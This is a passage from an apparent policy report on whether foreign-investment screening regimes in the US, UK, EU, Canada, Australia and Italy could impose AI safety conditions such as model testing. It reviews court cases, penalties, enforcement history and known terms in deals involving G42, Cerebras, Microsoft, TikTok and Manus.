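Some conditions already have little to do with real security risks. Heifetz and Grotto report that CFIUS lawyers, along with many officials, agree that the committee increasingly uses mitigation to protect itself against political criticism. They propose that the deputy secretary of each lead agency certify in writing that the terms are necessary and properly tailored. This would make it harder to add a general safety duty to an agreement, since a senior official would have to sign a statement linking that duty to the deal.

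### What the courts can review

Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, brought the leading case on challenges to CFIUS. In 2012, it bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, some of them near US Navy sites, and filed with CFIUS only after the purchase. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies, and Ralls sued, arguing that the government had taken its property without showing it the evidence.

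The government argued that the Code barred the courts from hearing the case. The D.C. Circuit (2014) disagreed, holding that the bar covers the president's final decision to suspend or prohibit a deal, but not a constitutional challenge to the process that led to the decision. Ralls had gained full property rights when it completed the purchase, and it had not given them up by failing to seek approval first. It was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The court did not require the government to disclose classified information, and it would not second-guess the president's judgement about national security.

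The ruling gave Ralls better procedure but did not return the wind farms. The government later settled and let Ralls sell them to a buyer of its choice, according to Brower and Weigel. CFIUS now sends parties a letter with the unclassified evidence before it acts against a deal, but it does not send its analysis of why it has jurisdiction.

An AI developer might have a stronger claim to fair procedure than an investor whose deal is still pending, because the developer already owns its models while the investor does not yet own the shares. In Ralls, the D.C. Circuit noted that a mitigation order may affect the property interests of a party to a deal. If CFIUS imposed a testing duty on a developer, the developer could therefore ask for the unclassified evidence that its investor created the risk. If CFIUS had none, the lack of a nexus between the investor and the risk would be obvious.

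The developer could also challenge the duty itself. The U.S. Code bars judicial review of the president's decisions and findings, but the ban does not mention conditions that CFIUS imposes. Brower and Weigel think a party could challenge a final CFIUS order as arbitrary or contrary to law under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on agency action. The party could also claim that CFIUS had exceeded its statutory powers. Since 2018, such cases have had to go to the D.C. Circuit.

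A developer that could defeat a safety condition in court might still lose the deal. If it refused a testing duty, CFIUS could refer the deal to the president, who could block it without defending the decision on its merits in court. A developer that badly needed the money might therefore accept a condition it expected to defeat. Abdelhady argues that the two findings the president must make first help keep this power within national security bounds, but they do so only if the president takes them seriously.

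### Doubts after Loper Bright

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that courts must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means and should no longer defer to an agency's reading merely because it is reasonable. Courts have traditionally deferred to CFIUS, but that deference is therefore less secure on questions of law. They are still likely to respect its judgements about the facts of a security threat.

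For safety conditions, the phrase most open to legal challenge is "arises as a result of". CFIUS might read it to cover any danger from a model that foreign money helped to build. A court could now reject that reading even if it was reasonable.

CFIUS has more freedom to define "threat", because Congress expressly told it to do so by regulation. It could propose a wider definition that included accidents at companies with foreign investors. But the nexus requirement would still apply, so CFIUS would have to persuade a court that the deal had caused the risk.

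A dispute over TikTok raised a related problem for duties that cover future models. In 2017, the Chinese company ByteDance bought Musical.ly, an app with American operations, and reportedly used part of its software to build TikTok. When the first Trump administration tried to force a sale of TikTok's American business, ByteDance argued that CFIUS had power only over the acquired business, not over what ByteDance built later. The courts had not ruled on the argument by January 2025, when Brower and Weigel described the case.

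A developer could similarly argue that a model it trained three years after a deal was never part of the deal. The argument would be weaker than ByteDance's, because the investor would still own part of the company that trained the new model. It would be weaker still if the agreement explicitly named future models and the investor had a continuing right to technical information about them.

### The America First Investment Policy

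A condition that passes the legal test must also fit current policy. The White House memorandum of February 2025 rules out complex, open-ended agreements only for investments from foreign adversaries, a group that includes China and Russia. For investments from countries such as Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, the memorandum states a general preference for concrete, time-limited actions, which allows exceptions.

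The memorandum does not change the statute, and it creates no enforceable rights against the government. A developer could not ask a court to cancel a permanent testing duty on the ground that it conflicted with the policy. But the developer could quote the policy to officials during negotiations, and they would need a good reason to depart from it.

The policy itself also requires investors that use its fast-track process to avoid partnering with foreign adversaries, a continuing duty with no obvious completion date. CFIUS's risk matrix, published seventeen months after the memorandum, still lists periodic testing, outside monitors and inspection rights. Dechert expects the policy to encourage narrower terms, perhaps through letters of assurance, which suggests a change in the form of conditions more than an end to long-running ones.

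A negotiator could make a continuing safety duty more acceptable by dividing it into specific tasks. The developer might have to give testers access to each new model above a stated capability level for a fixed number of days, and then receive written confirmation that it had complied. The duty could last only as long as the investor kept its board seat or technical access. This time limit would also strengthen the nexus, because the duty would end when the investor could no longer create the risk.

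The terms could also have a fixed end date with an option to renew. Heifetz and Grotto suggest five years, after which senior officials would have to find that the terms were still necessary. A five-year term may suit a factory, but AI models can change a great deal in that time. A testing duty could expire just as the models became most dangerous, and renewal would depend on the administration then in office.

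The policy's support for passive investment may matter more than its opposition to long agreements. The policy welcomes passive stakes from all foreign persons, and CFIUS generally cannot review such stakes. The government is therefore encouraging foreign investors to use the deal structure that gives it the least opportunity to attach safety conditions.

### How CFIUS compares with other existing powers

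LawAI's survey, which appears to date from 2024, looks at how the US government could track and license frontier AI without new legislation. It ranks eleven groups of legal powers by likely usefulness, with CFIUS sixth. LawAI considers CFIUS "unlikely to be used to directly track or license" frontier models. It sees the committee mainly as a way to stop foreign rivals from acquiring American technology, and does not examine whether a mitigation agreement could impose testing or other safety duties on a developer.

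President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power to require developers to report safety test results and their measures for protecting model weights. The requirement applied to American developers whether or not they had foreign investors, so it did not depend on a deal. It was also easy to reverse, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The relevant parts of the act were due to expire that September unless Congress renewed them.

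Export controls rank second. They let Commerce require a licence before a company transfers technology abroad or shares it with foreigners, and Commerce can act quickly by sending a letter to a single company, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. Emergency economic powers rank third. They could allow the president to make certain foreign transactions conditional on safety evaluations, but only after declaring an emergency that originates wholly or substantially abroad.

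Conditions on federal funding rank fourth, and they resemble CFIUS mitigation most closely. The government could require any company seeking a federal contract to accept outside audits, or to hold back a powerful model until it is certified. Courts apply a lenient test, requiring only a reasonably close link between contract conditions and the aim of economical and efficient procurement. A company could avoid the conditions by giving up federal money, much as a developer can avoid CFIUS by taking passive investment.

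The fifth source of authority is the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers. The commission has used them to obtain settlements that require better data security and outside audits, so it has experience with duties of this type. But because the commission focuses on consumers, these powers are not well suited to dangers such as weapons development.

These alternatives also limit what CFIUS can do, because it may use mitigation only where other laws are inadequate. If Commerce required a licence for every foreign transfer of a powerful model, a developer could argue that CFIUS no longer needed its own terms on such transfers. A law requiring safety tests for all frontier models would weaken the case for a CFIUS testing duty even further. LawAI concludes that comprehensive oversight would need such legislation, since no combination of existing powers is likely to be enough.

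## What screening laws outside the United States allow

Ministers in Canada and Australia have more freedom than CFIUS to set safety conditions, because they can weigh a deal's effects on the economy and the public as well as on security. Britain, the European Union and Italy use security tests closer to the American one. The table shows the maximum penalties for breaking a condition.

| Regime | Legal test | Reach over AI | Sample conditions | Maximum penalty |
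|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Terms must be necessary and proportionate to address a national security risk from the acquisition | Mandatory notice for stakes above 25% in companies doing certain AI work; ministers can call in other deals | Information security controls, limits on transferring intellectual property or data | £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater; five years in prison |
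| European Union (from 2028) | Terms must resolve a likely harm to security or public order from the investment | Prior approval for investments in developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Governance changes, limits on access to technology, cybersecurity measures | Each member state sets its own |
| Canada, net benefit | The takeover must be likely to benefit Canada overall | Large takeovers in any industry | Production, jobs and investment in Canada | C$25,000 a day; a court can also order a sale |
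| Canada, national security | The investment could injure national security | Any industry, including minority stakes | Controls on access to data, an independent monitor | As above |
| Australia | The deal must not be contrary to the national interest | Larger deals in any industry; lower thresholds for state investors | Data storage in Australia, independent audits | More than A$800 million; ten years in prison |
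| Italy | Threat of serious harm to security or to public interests in strategic sectors | AI is a strategic technology | Limits on data transfers and on the investor's influence | Twice the value of the deal |

On a C$10 billion deal, Italy's formula would allow a fine of C$20 billion, while a year of daily fines in Canada would total about C$9 million.

### Security tests in Britain, the EU and Italy

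Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers buyers of any nationality, including British ones. A buyer must notify the government before acquiring more than 25 percent of a company in certain sensitive sectors. These include AI, but only for companies whose AI work concerns identifying or tracking people or objects, advanced robotics, or cyber security. A frontier developer whose models find software flaws would probably qualify. The government has proposed narrowing the duty to notify for AI and widening it for data centres, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026).

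Ministers can also call in deals that nobody had to report, such as smaller stakes that give the buyer material influence over a company's policy, or licences of intellectual property. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, a type of deal that CFIUS would struggle to review. The Act also covers foreign companies that do business in Britain or supply customers there, so ministers could in principle review a Gulf fund's stake in an American developer with a London office, if the stake gave the fund enough influence.

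A minister sets conditions through a final order, a binding decision that can also block or reverse a deal. The minister must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the acquisition creates a national security risk, and must reasonably consider the terms necessary and proportionate for dealing with it. A duty to test every future model would therefore face the same objection as in the United States.

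British ministers do not have to find a foreign threat. Suppose an American or British company bought a careful AI developer and planned to dismiss its safety staff. The takeover itself could make a dangerous release more likely, and a minister could argue that outside testing was necessary to address that risk. No minister appears to have tried this argument. The minister would need evidence of the buyer's plans and would have to show that the likely harm affected national security, not only consumer safety.

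British courts are unlikely to examine such a judgement closely. A final order in 2022 required LetterOne, an investment company whose founders included Russian businessmen, to sell the British broadband provider Upp. LetterOne challenged the order in court, partly on the ground that it was disproportionate, and lost in 2024. The High Court gave ministers wide latitude on national security. A developer challenging a testing duty would probably do better to argue that the deal created no security risk than that the duty cost too much.

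The EU adopted a new screening regulation in June 2026. It came into force on 16 July but will apply only from 17 January 2028, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026). A looser regulation from 2019 applies until then. Member states will still decide their own cases. The European Commission can give an opinion and propose conditions but cannot impose them. All 27 member states already had a screening regime by April 2026, according to Weil (2026), so the main change for AI is a common minimum for screening.

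Under the European Union's *Regulation on the Screening of Foreign Investments in the Union* (2026), every member state must require prior approval for foreign investments in companies that research or develop general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". This category comes from the EU's AI Act, which presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations. The approval requirement would very likely apply to investments in any frontier developer established in the EU, but it does not cover purely financial stakes or businesses that an investor builds from scratch.

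European officials can consider contracts and a supplier's leverage over its customer when judging whether an investor has real influence. If an AI developer depends on one foreign company for computing power and that company buys a small stake in it, a member state might treat the stake and the dependence together as effective participation in management. A supply contract with no investment would fall outside the regulation.

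The regulation defines a mitigating measure as a condition that resolves a likely harm "arising from a foreign investment", so it has its own nexus requirement. It covers more kinds of harm than American law does, because it includes harm to public order. Its preamble mentions risks to essential public services and to the survival of the population. An AI catastrophe would be serious enough, but the authority would still have to explain how the investment made it more likely.

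Authorities must also consider whether other EU or national laws could deal with the harm, and in AI safety they often could. The AI Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and protect them against theft, whoever owns the company. An investment condition would be most useful for dangers specific to an investor, such as its engineers' access to model weights. The regulation's non-exhaustive list of possible conditions includes limits on access to technology and changes to governance, but not model testing.

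Member states must be able to impose "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties on foreign investors that break conditions, but the regulation does not require the same power over the company that receives the money. This leaves a gap in enforcing safety terms, because in an AI deal that company would have to arrange testing and secure the weights. National laws can go further, so the size of the gap will vary. However, authorities must consider whether an investor significantly or repeatedly broke earlier conditions in another member state.

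Italy's screening law, known as the golden power, lets the government veto or set conditions on deals and some company decisions in strategic sectors, including AI. To use these powers outside defence, the government must generally find an exceptional threat of serious harm to public interests that sector-specific rules do not already address.

Italian ministers have read their powers broadly. In 2025, when the Italian bank UniCredit bid for its rival Banco BPM, the government demanded that UniCredit leave Russia and maintain certain levels of lending in Italy, among other terms. An administrative court in Rome struck down some of these terms and upheld others, and UniCredit dropped the bid. The government had thus been able to impose terms with a strongly economic purpose under Italy's security test until a party with enough at stake challenged them in court.

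### Wider tests in Canada and Australia

Canada conducts two separate reviews under the Investment Canada Act. In a net benefit review, a minister decides whether a large foreign takeover is likely to benefit the country overall, weighing factors such as employment, technological development and fit with national policies. Buyers usually offer binding promises, called undertakings, to secure approval.

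Suppose a foreign company wanted to buy Cohere, a Canadian developer of large language models. The buyer could promise to let Canadian government scientists test each new model before release, and the minister could count this promise as a benefit to Canada's technological development and AI policy. For AI safety, the main advantage of this broad legal test is that the minister would weigh the whole deal, so nobody would have to show that the buyer had made the models more dangerous.

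The buyer could argue that the listed factors are economic and don't include safety. A minister would have a fair answer if Canadian policy treated safe AI as an industrial goal. The buyer would also have little reason to object to a promise it had offered itself.

The bigger limitation is that net benefit reviews cover only acquisitions of control above a financial threshold, which is more than C$1 billion for most private buyers. A sovereign fund that bought 5 percent of a developer would not face a net benefit review, whatever rights came with the shares. Canada can review such a stake only under its national security test, so the broader net benefit test does not apply to the deals that bring frontier developers most of their foreign money.

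In 2024, Canada amended its investment screening law to let the responsible minister accept undertakings that address a national security risk, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Canadian Foreign Investment Law*. Mondaq reports that undertakings resolved six of the 16 extended security reviews in the year to March 2025.

TikTok's Canadian business shows how extensive such undertakings can be. The government ordered TikTok to wind up the business in November 2024, but had to reconsider after a Federal Court order. In March 2026 it let the company stay on new binding terms (Government of Canada, *Minister Joly’s statement on the outcome of the further national security review*, 2026). According to Mondaq, those terms require TikTok to control access to Canadian users' data through security gateways and privacy technology, appoint an independent monitor, and improve its protections for minors.

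Of the three commitments, the one on minors is closest to a general safety duty. An app can harm children whether its owner is Chinese or Canadian, so CFIUS would find it hard to link such a term to a foreign threat. Canada still obtained it in a national security review. Data about children is arguably a security concern, and the published summary does not give the government's reasoning. TikTok also may have faced closure if it had refused the terms. The case is therefore good evidence of what a company will accept under pressure, but it does little to show whether a court would uphold such terms.

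Australia's main test is whether a deal would be contrary to the national interest, which the law does not define. Official policy lists national security, competition, tax, the investor's character and the effect on the economy and the community as factors. The Treasurer can attach conditions that keep a deal from harming any of these interests. As in the United States, the harm must come from the deal, but it need not be a security harm. If a foreign company bought the supplier of an AI system that Australian hospitals used, the Treasurer could require independent safety testing to protect patients. Some smaller deals are subject only to a narrower national security test.

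### Few developers to regulate

A broad test does little for AI safety if a country has no frontier developer for foreigners to buy. Australia has none, and Canada has Cohere, whose models are behind the best American ones. The EU's best-known developer is Mistral, in France. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip equipment, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025, but the new EU regulation would not have covered the deal because ASML is not a foreign investor.

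Britain has more at stake because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the 2021 Act covers only deals completed from November 2020, so ministers could not set terms without a new acquisition. For now, Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from several developers with their agreement, though a final order might make such testing compulsory.

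A government could still try to bind a foreign developer when the developer makes a local purchase. If an American developer wanted to buy a small Australian software company, the Treasurer could ask for the right to test all of the developer's models. The developer would almost certainly abandon the purchase, because a company will accept a condition that burdens its worldwide business only if the local deal is valuable enough to justify it.

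Data centres are a better opportunity because many countries with no frontier developer have data centres that run frontier models, and foreign investors often buy them. Australia or Canada could require such a buyer to protect any model weights on the premises, restrict staff access and accept inspections. These terms would fit even a narrow security test because they concern the business being bought, but they would not cover how the developer trained or tested its models elsewhere.

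### The Stelco case

Canada's best-known attempt to enforce undertakings was against U.S. Steel, which bought the Canadian steelmaker Stelco in 2007 and promised to maintain certain levels of production and employment. In 2009, during the recession, U.S. Steel shut down most of its Canadian operations. The industry minister formally demanded that the company comply. The minister was not satisfied with its explanation and applied to the Federal Court that July, according to Industry Canada (2009).

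Canada first asked a court to enforce undertakings from an investment review in its case against U.S. Steel, according to Davies' *Canadian Government Reaches Settlement With U.S. Steel In Investment Canada Act Proceedings* (2011). The government wanted an order requiring the company to comply and a penalty of C$10,000 for each day of breach. U.S. Steel relied on official guidelines that excuse investors when factors beyond their control clearly prevent them from keeping a promise. It also argued that the penalties were so severe that it should have the protections of a criminal defendant, including the presumption of innocence.

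Two courts rejected the constitutional argument, and in November 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear an appeal. The parties settled less than three weeks later. According to Industry Canada (2011), U.S. Steel agreed to operate its two main plants until 2015, invest at least C$50 million more in its Canadian facilities and give C$3 million to local community and education programmes. The minister claimed that the government would probably not have won these benefits in court. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the recession excused the company.

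Canadian Labour Reporter's *Case for breaking job promises dropped, $50-million investment pledged* put the possible penalties at just over C$11 million, only about 1 percent of what U.S. Steel had paid for Stelco. The fine alone can hardly have persuaded the company to promise C$50 million. The prospect of a court order and the company's wish to stay on good terms with the Canadian government probably mattered more. Canada has since raised the maximum penalty to C$25,000 a day, which would have come to about C$28 million over the same period.

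The 2011 settlement secured the business only until September 2014, when Stelco, by then called U.S. Steel Canada, sought protection from its creditors. Lawyers for its non-union employees and retirees asked to see the settlement, and the government and both companies refused. In January 2016, Ontario's Court of Appeal held that the Investment Canada Act did not make the agreement confidential, according to *Ontario Court of Appeal Overturns CCAA Judge on Disclosure* (2016) by Koskie Minsky, the law firm that brought the appeal. A lower court still had to decide whether another legal privilege protected the agreement, so more than four years after the settlement, the people whose jobs and pensions were at stake could not read it.

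An AI developer could use the same defences. If it released a model without the promised tests, it might say that a rival's launch had left it no choice, so an undertaking would need to define acceptable excuses narrowly. Delay would also do more harm than in the steel case, because a developer can release several generations of models in the nearly two and a half years that passed between the court application and the settlement. A developer also cannot recall published weights in the way that a steelmaker can reopen a plant.

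Davies notes that investors who cannot keep their undertakings usually negotiate new ones, which Canadian law has expressly allowed since 2009. This flexibility makes sense for job targets in a recession, but with safety terms, a developer might treat its original promise as an opening offer.

### Enforcement in Britain, Australia and Italy

Britain discloses more about its conditions than the United States does. The government must publish a notice of every final order (UK government, 2022). Final orders fell from 17 to nine in the year to March 2026, according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026). Katten reports that one blocked a deal and the other eight set conditions. The government received 1,324 notifications that year, so conditions are far rarer than in the United States, although the British system covers many more routine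 deals.

One published order resembles a likely AI case. Emirates Telecommunications Group, which the United Arab Emirates controls, built up a stake of almost 15 percent in Vodafone, with a right to a board seat. In January 2024, ministers allowed the relationship on conditions that included a national security committee at Vodafone to oversee sensitive work. The conditions changed how the British company governed itself as well as restricting the investor. A minister could cite the order as a precedent for a similar committee at an AI developer with a Gulf shareholder, but the committee's purpose would have to be security, not safety in general.

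There appears to be no public record of a fine or prosecution in Britain for breaking a final order. Companies may be complying, since the penalties are severe and the orders few, but it is also possible that breaches go unnoticed or that officials settle them quietly. The published notices summarise the terms but do not show whether companies follow them.

Australia relies heavily on audits that companies pay for, and little is known about the results. In 2020, Australian media reported, citing leaked documents, that the energy supplier Alinta was not meeting data protection conditions from its 2017 sale to a Hong Kong group. No court case appears to have followed. The Treasurer has been tougher in enforcing orders to sell shares. In 2024, the Treasurer ordered five investors to sell their shares in Northern Minerals, a rare earths company, because of concerns about links to China, and a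 year later sued one of them for allegedly failing to comply.

Italian decrees often name a ministry or committee to monitor the conditions and require regular reports from the company. In 2018 the government imposed its best-known fine, €74.3 million, on the telephone company TIM for not reporting in time that the French group Vivendi had gained control of it. TIM contested the fine, which did not involve a broken condition. As in Britain and Australia, there is little public evidence of how well Italy enforces continuing duties, and most AI safety conditions would be continuing duties.

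### China's order against Meta and Manus

China has reviewed a cross-border AI deal and reversed it after completion. Meta bought Butterfly Effect on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. The company makes Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users. It began in China in 2022. After raising $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, it closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). The move helped it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies.

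China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered Meta in spring 2026 to undo its purchase of the AI company Manus. Beijing cited national security, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By June, Meta had cut all operational and data ties with Manus, Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. Manus's founders were then seeking $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026).

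In August, Manus told users that it would become independent again and delete some users' data from after the purchase. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the outcome a rare unwinding of a prominent cross-border technology deal.

China's investment rules also allow approval with conditions, but there is no public sign that Beijing offered Meta any. Beijing wanted to keep Chinese AI talent and technology out of American hands, so a requirement to test the product would not have addressed its concern. The case is therefore not a model for safety conditions, but it shows that a government can exercise authority over an AI company that has moved its headquarters abroad, at least if the founders, staff or technology have strong ties to the country it left.

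The case also shows the limits of reversing a deal. Meta could return the shares, block access to its systems and delete data. But its staff had been able to study the product and work with the product's engineers for several months, and no order could remove the knowledge they had gained.

### When states set conflicting terms

No international body decides whose terms prevail when two governments review the same deal. Each government's order binds the companies, people and assets that government can reach. Parties that need several approvals therefore have to satisfy every government, restructure the deal or give it up.

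Most differences between countries' safety terms are only in strictness. If Britain required annual security audits and the United States required them every six months, a developer could follow the American schedule and send both governments the results. The strictest country's terms would then apply in practice in the other countries too.

Sometimes, however, a developer cannot obey two countries' terms at once. For example, CFIUS might allow only American citizens to handle a developer's model weights, while Britain might require access to them for its testers in London. Rules on location can also conflict. EU authorities may require a company to store specific data within the EU, and CFIUS often requires operations to stay in the United States. A company can usually store its European and American customers' data separately, but it cannot divide model weights in the same way, and keeping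 a full copy in each place would give thieves another target.

The EU's new regulation is only a partial solution. When several member states review the same deal, they must coordinate closely and, where appropriate, discuss whether their decisions are compatible. But no state can overrule another, and the regulation allows, but does not require, cooperation with countries outside the EU.

Governments can also use other laws to obstruct another government's order. In 2020, while the United States was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business, China placed export controls on the type of recommendation technology TikTok used. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, then needed Beijing's permission to include the algorithm in a sale.

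Allied governments could avoid many conflicts by comparing draft terms before the parties sign them. For example, an American agreement restricting access to model weights could exempt named British testers working at a secure site in the United States. Officials would have to arrange this early because each country's review has its own deadlines and confidentiality rules, and because a developer that had accepted one government's terms would need that government's consent to change them.

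## Conditions attached to AI, chip and data deals so far

No published condition on a foreign investment deal appears to require testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. The known terms in AI, chip and data deals mostly restrict foreign access to technology or data. The evidence is limited because outsiders learn about CFIUS agreements mostly from company filings, unnamed sources and the occasional lawsuit. Some of the terms below come from export licences or private contracts, because governments have used those alongside investment review.

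| Deal | Known outcome or terms | Who checks | Term on model safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's investment in Cerebras | Switch to non-voting shares before clearance | Unknown | None known |
| Prosperity7's stake in Rain AI | Sale of the stake | No continuing terms known | None known |
| Microsoft's investment in G42 | Security, export controls, data protection, customer checks, "responsible AI" | The companies themselves; no outside checker named | "Responsible AI", with no public definition |
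| Chip exports to the United Arab Emirates | Security and compliance duties; a list of approved buyers | The Commerce Department, with a voluntary tracking system at G42 | None known |
| TikTok's draft agreement (rejected) | Separate subsidiary, data limits, code inspection, power to suspend the app | Oracle, a second inspector, a monitor and an auditor | Inspection of recommendation software for foreign interference |

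### G42 and Cerebras

Cerebras, a Californian company, makes unusually large AI chips. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, provided more than 80 percent of Cerebras's revenue and planned to buy more than 22 million of Cerebras's shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). NBC Miami puts the price at $335 million. G42 previously had close ties to the Chinese technology company Huawei, so an obvious worry was that chip technology might reach China.

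Cerebras and G42 voluntarily notified CFIUS of a sale of voting shares to G42. They later switched the deal to non-voting shares and argued that CFIUS should not review such a purchase. In September 2024 they asked to withdraw the notice, but CFIUS was still considering the case six months later, AGBI (2025) reported. The delay held up Cerebras's stock market listing. On 31 March 2025, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee.

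Neither side published any conditions. The switch to non-voting shares is therefore the only known change before clearance, and the companies may have made it to satisfy officials, to escape review, or both. It removed G42's votes but left Cerebras dependent on G42 for four-fifths of its revenue, so G42 could still ask for a lot.

By December 2025, G42 was no longer listed as an investor in Cerebras but remained its biggest customer, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). If CFIUS had tied any conditions to the shareholding, they may have lost their purpose then, even though the commercial relationship continued. The same could happen to an AI safety duty that lasts only as long as an investor keeps its stake.

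The public terms on that commercial relationship come from export controls. Cerebras (2026) disclosed in its stock market prospectus that its licences to ship systems to G42 and to an Abu Dhabi university require both seller and customer to take "rigorous security and compliance" measures against diversion and abuse. If either fails to comply, the government can revoke the licence, even after Cerebras has built the machines, and can impose fines and criminal penalties. This gives the government considerable leverage, but there is no public sign that "abuse" includes training a dangerous model.

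### Prosperity7 and Rain AI

Prosperity7, a venture capital fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, led a $25 million funding round in 2022 for Rain AI, a Californian chip startup also backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman. CFIUS later told the fund to unwind the investment, and the fund sold its shares, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023).

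No president issued a public order, so the fund probably sold to avoid one. CFIUS may have proposed conditions first, but none are known. The case shows that CFIUS will act against a small investment in AI hardware after it has been made. It is a poor model for safety conditions, because the sale ended the foreign relationship and any legal basis for imposing duties on the startup.

### Microsoft and G42

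In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. CFIUS was not the obvious reviewer, since an American company was buying into a foreign one, but the Biden administration had "largely orchestrated" the deal, according to a New York Times report cited by GZERO Media. The administration's leverage probably came from export controls, because the partners needed American permission to install advanced chips in the Emirates.

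Microsoft and G42 attached an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement to the investment. Despite the agreement's name, Microsoft (2025) describes it as a binding framework "between two private companies", which drew it up in close consultation with both governments. Microsoft also consulted members of Congress from both parties and changed the text in response.

Under the agreement, both companies must meet or exceed American standards in several areas:

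- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible AI
- checks on the identity of customers

The security and export terms protect chips and models from theft or diversion, and the customer checks limit who can rent computing power. Only the "responsible AI" term could cover how a model behaves. In its original announcement, Microsoft (2024) wrote of "secure, trusted, and responsible development and deployment of AI", a phrase broad enough to include safety testing. But the term is tied to American standards, and no federal law in 2024 set general safety standards for AI models. Unless the unpublished text has more detail, G42 could meet this part of the agreement without testing any model for dangerous capabilities.

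It is also unclear who could enforce the assurance agreement. Normally only the parties to a contract, here Microsoft and G42, can sue over a breach, though the US government could respond to one by refusing chip licences. AGBI reports that G42 also had to cut off Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the United States before the investment could go ahead. That national security agreement may be a separate document, or AGBI may be loosely describing the assurance agreement. If it is separate, it may give the government direct rights that the companies' contract does not.

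Microsoft reports that it has built a compliance system based on industry practice and auditing standards, but it names no outside auditor or government inspector. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board as part of the investment, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025). The seat gives Microsoft insight into G42, but Smith is a Microsoft executive, whereas a security director has to put national security first.

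Microsoft has good reason to police its partner G42, since it could lose export licences over a scandal at the company. But it plans to spend $15.2 billion in the Emirates between 2023 and 2029 and relies on G42 there, so it also has good reason to keep quiet about a minor breach. An outside auditor who reported to the US government would have less of a conflict of interest.

The agreement shows that AI companies will accept a contract covering responsible AI as part of an investment. To use the same promises, CFIUS would have to put them into a mitigation agreement that properly defines responsible AI.

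### Chip exports to the Emirates

Microsoft's chip licences came with security conditions. The Biden administration let the company ship the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips to the Emirates, and the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more in September 2025. Microsoft describes the safeguards for the later licences as "updated and stringent" but has not published them.

In May 2025 the two governments agreed on a wider AI partnership, including a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Fortune (2025) reported that the Emirati ambassador called it a new "Gold Standard" for securing AI models, chips, data and access. Securing a model here probably means preventing people from stealing or misusing it.

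A preliminary plan would have let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Committee Democrats that alleges corruption in these decisions. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for G42.

The most detailed published safeguard is the Common Operating Picture, a tracking system that G42 is piloting. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the system would use cryptography to track every job on a G42 computing cluster and automatically check that only authorised customers have access. American officials could see the results in real time. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, welcomed the system but called it "a voluntary framework", so G42 could presumably stop using it without breaking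 a legal duty.

Senate Banking Democrats object that G42 owns the underlying framework and could shape the standards to suit its own chip purchases. The objection is fair, although companies usually have to supply much of the data for inspections of their own equipment. The system's reliability depends on whether American officials can check that data independently, for instance against power use or records from the chips themselves. If the system works, it could also show which customer was carrying out an unusually large training run, but not whether the resulting model was dangerous.

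In July 2026, BIS dropped the individual licence requirement for many of these shipments. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), its rule in the Federal Register, lets Emirati government agencies receive advanced chips without a licence. G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, can also receive them without one. General bans on dangerous end uses and users still apply, but the rule does not require model testing and does not mention G42's tracking system.

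The rule removes a convenient way to set safety conditions, which is to write them into an individual buyer's licence. The US government still has some leverage over G42 and Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to stay on the list, and BIS could ask for safety commitments in return. Even if G42 moved to the United States, CFIUS could review its later purchases of American AI companies as long as Emirati owners controlled it.

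### What TikTok offered

TikTok's draft national security agreement is the best public example of how outsiders might inspect a complex software system under a mitigation agreement. The *Joint Appendix* (2024) for TikTok's later U.S. Supreme Court case includes a redacted version from August 2022. In its court petition, TikTok (2024) described a 90-page draft and more than $2 billion of spending on related protections.

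The draft resulted from the CFIUS review of ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly. CFIUS concluded in August 2020 that no terms would resolve its concerns, and President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American assets. TikTok sued, and in February 2021 the court paused the case so that the company could negotiate with the Biden administration. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls and nine written presentations over the next two years.

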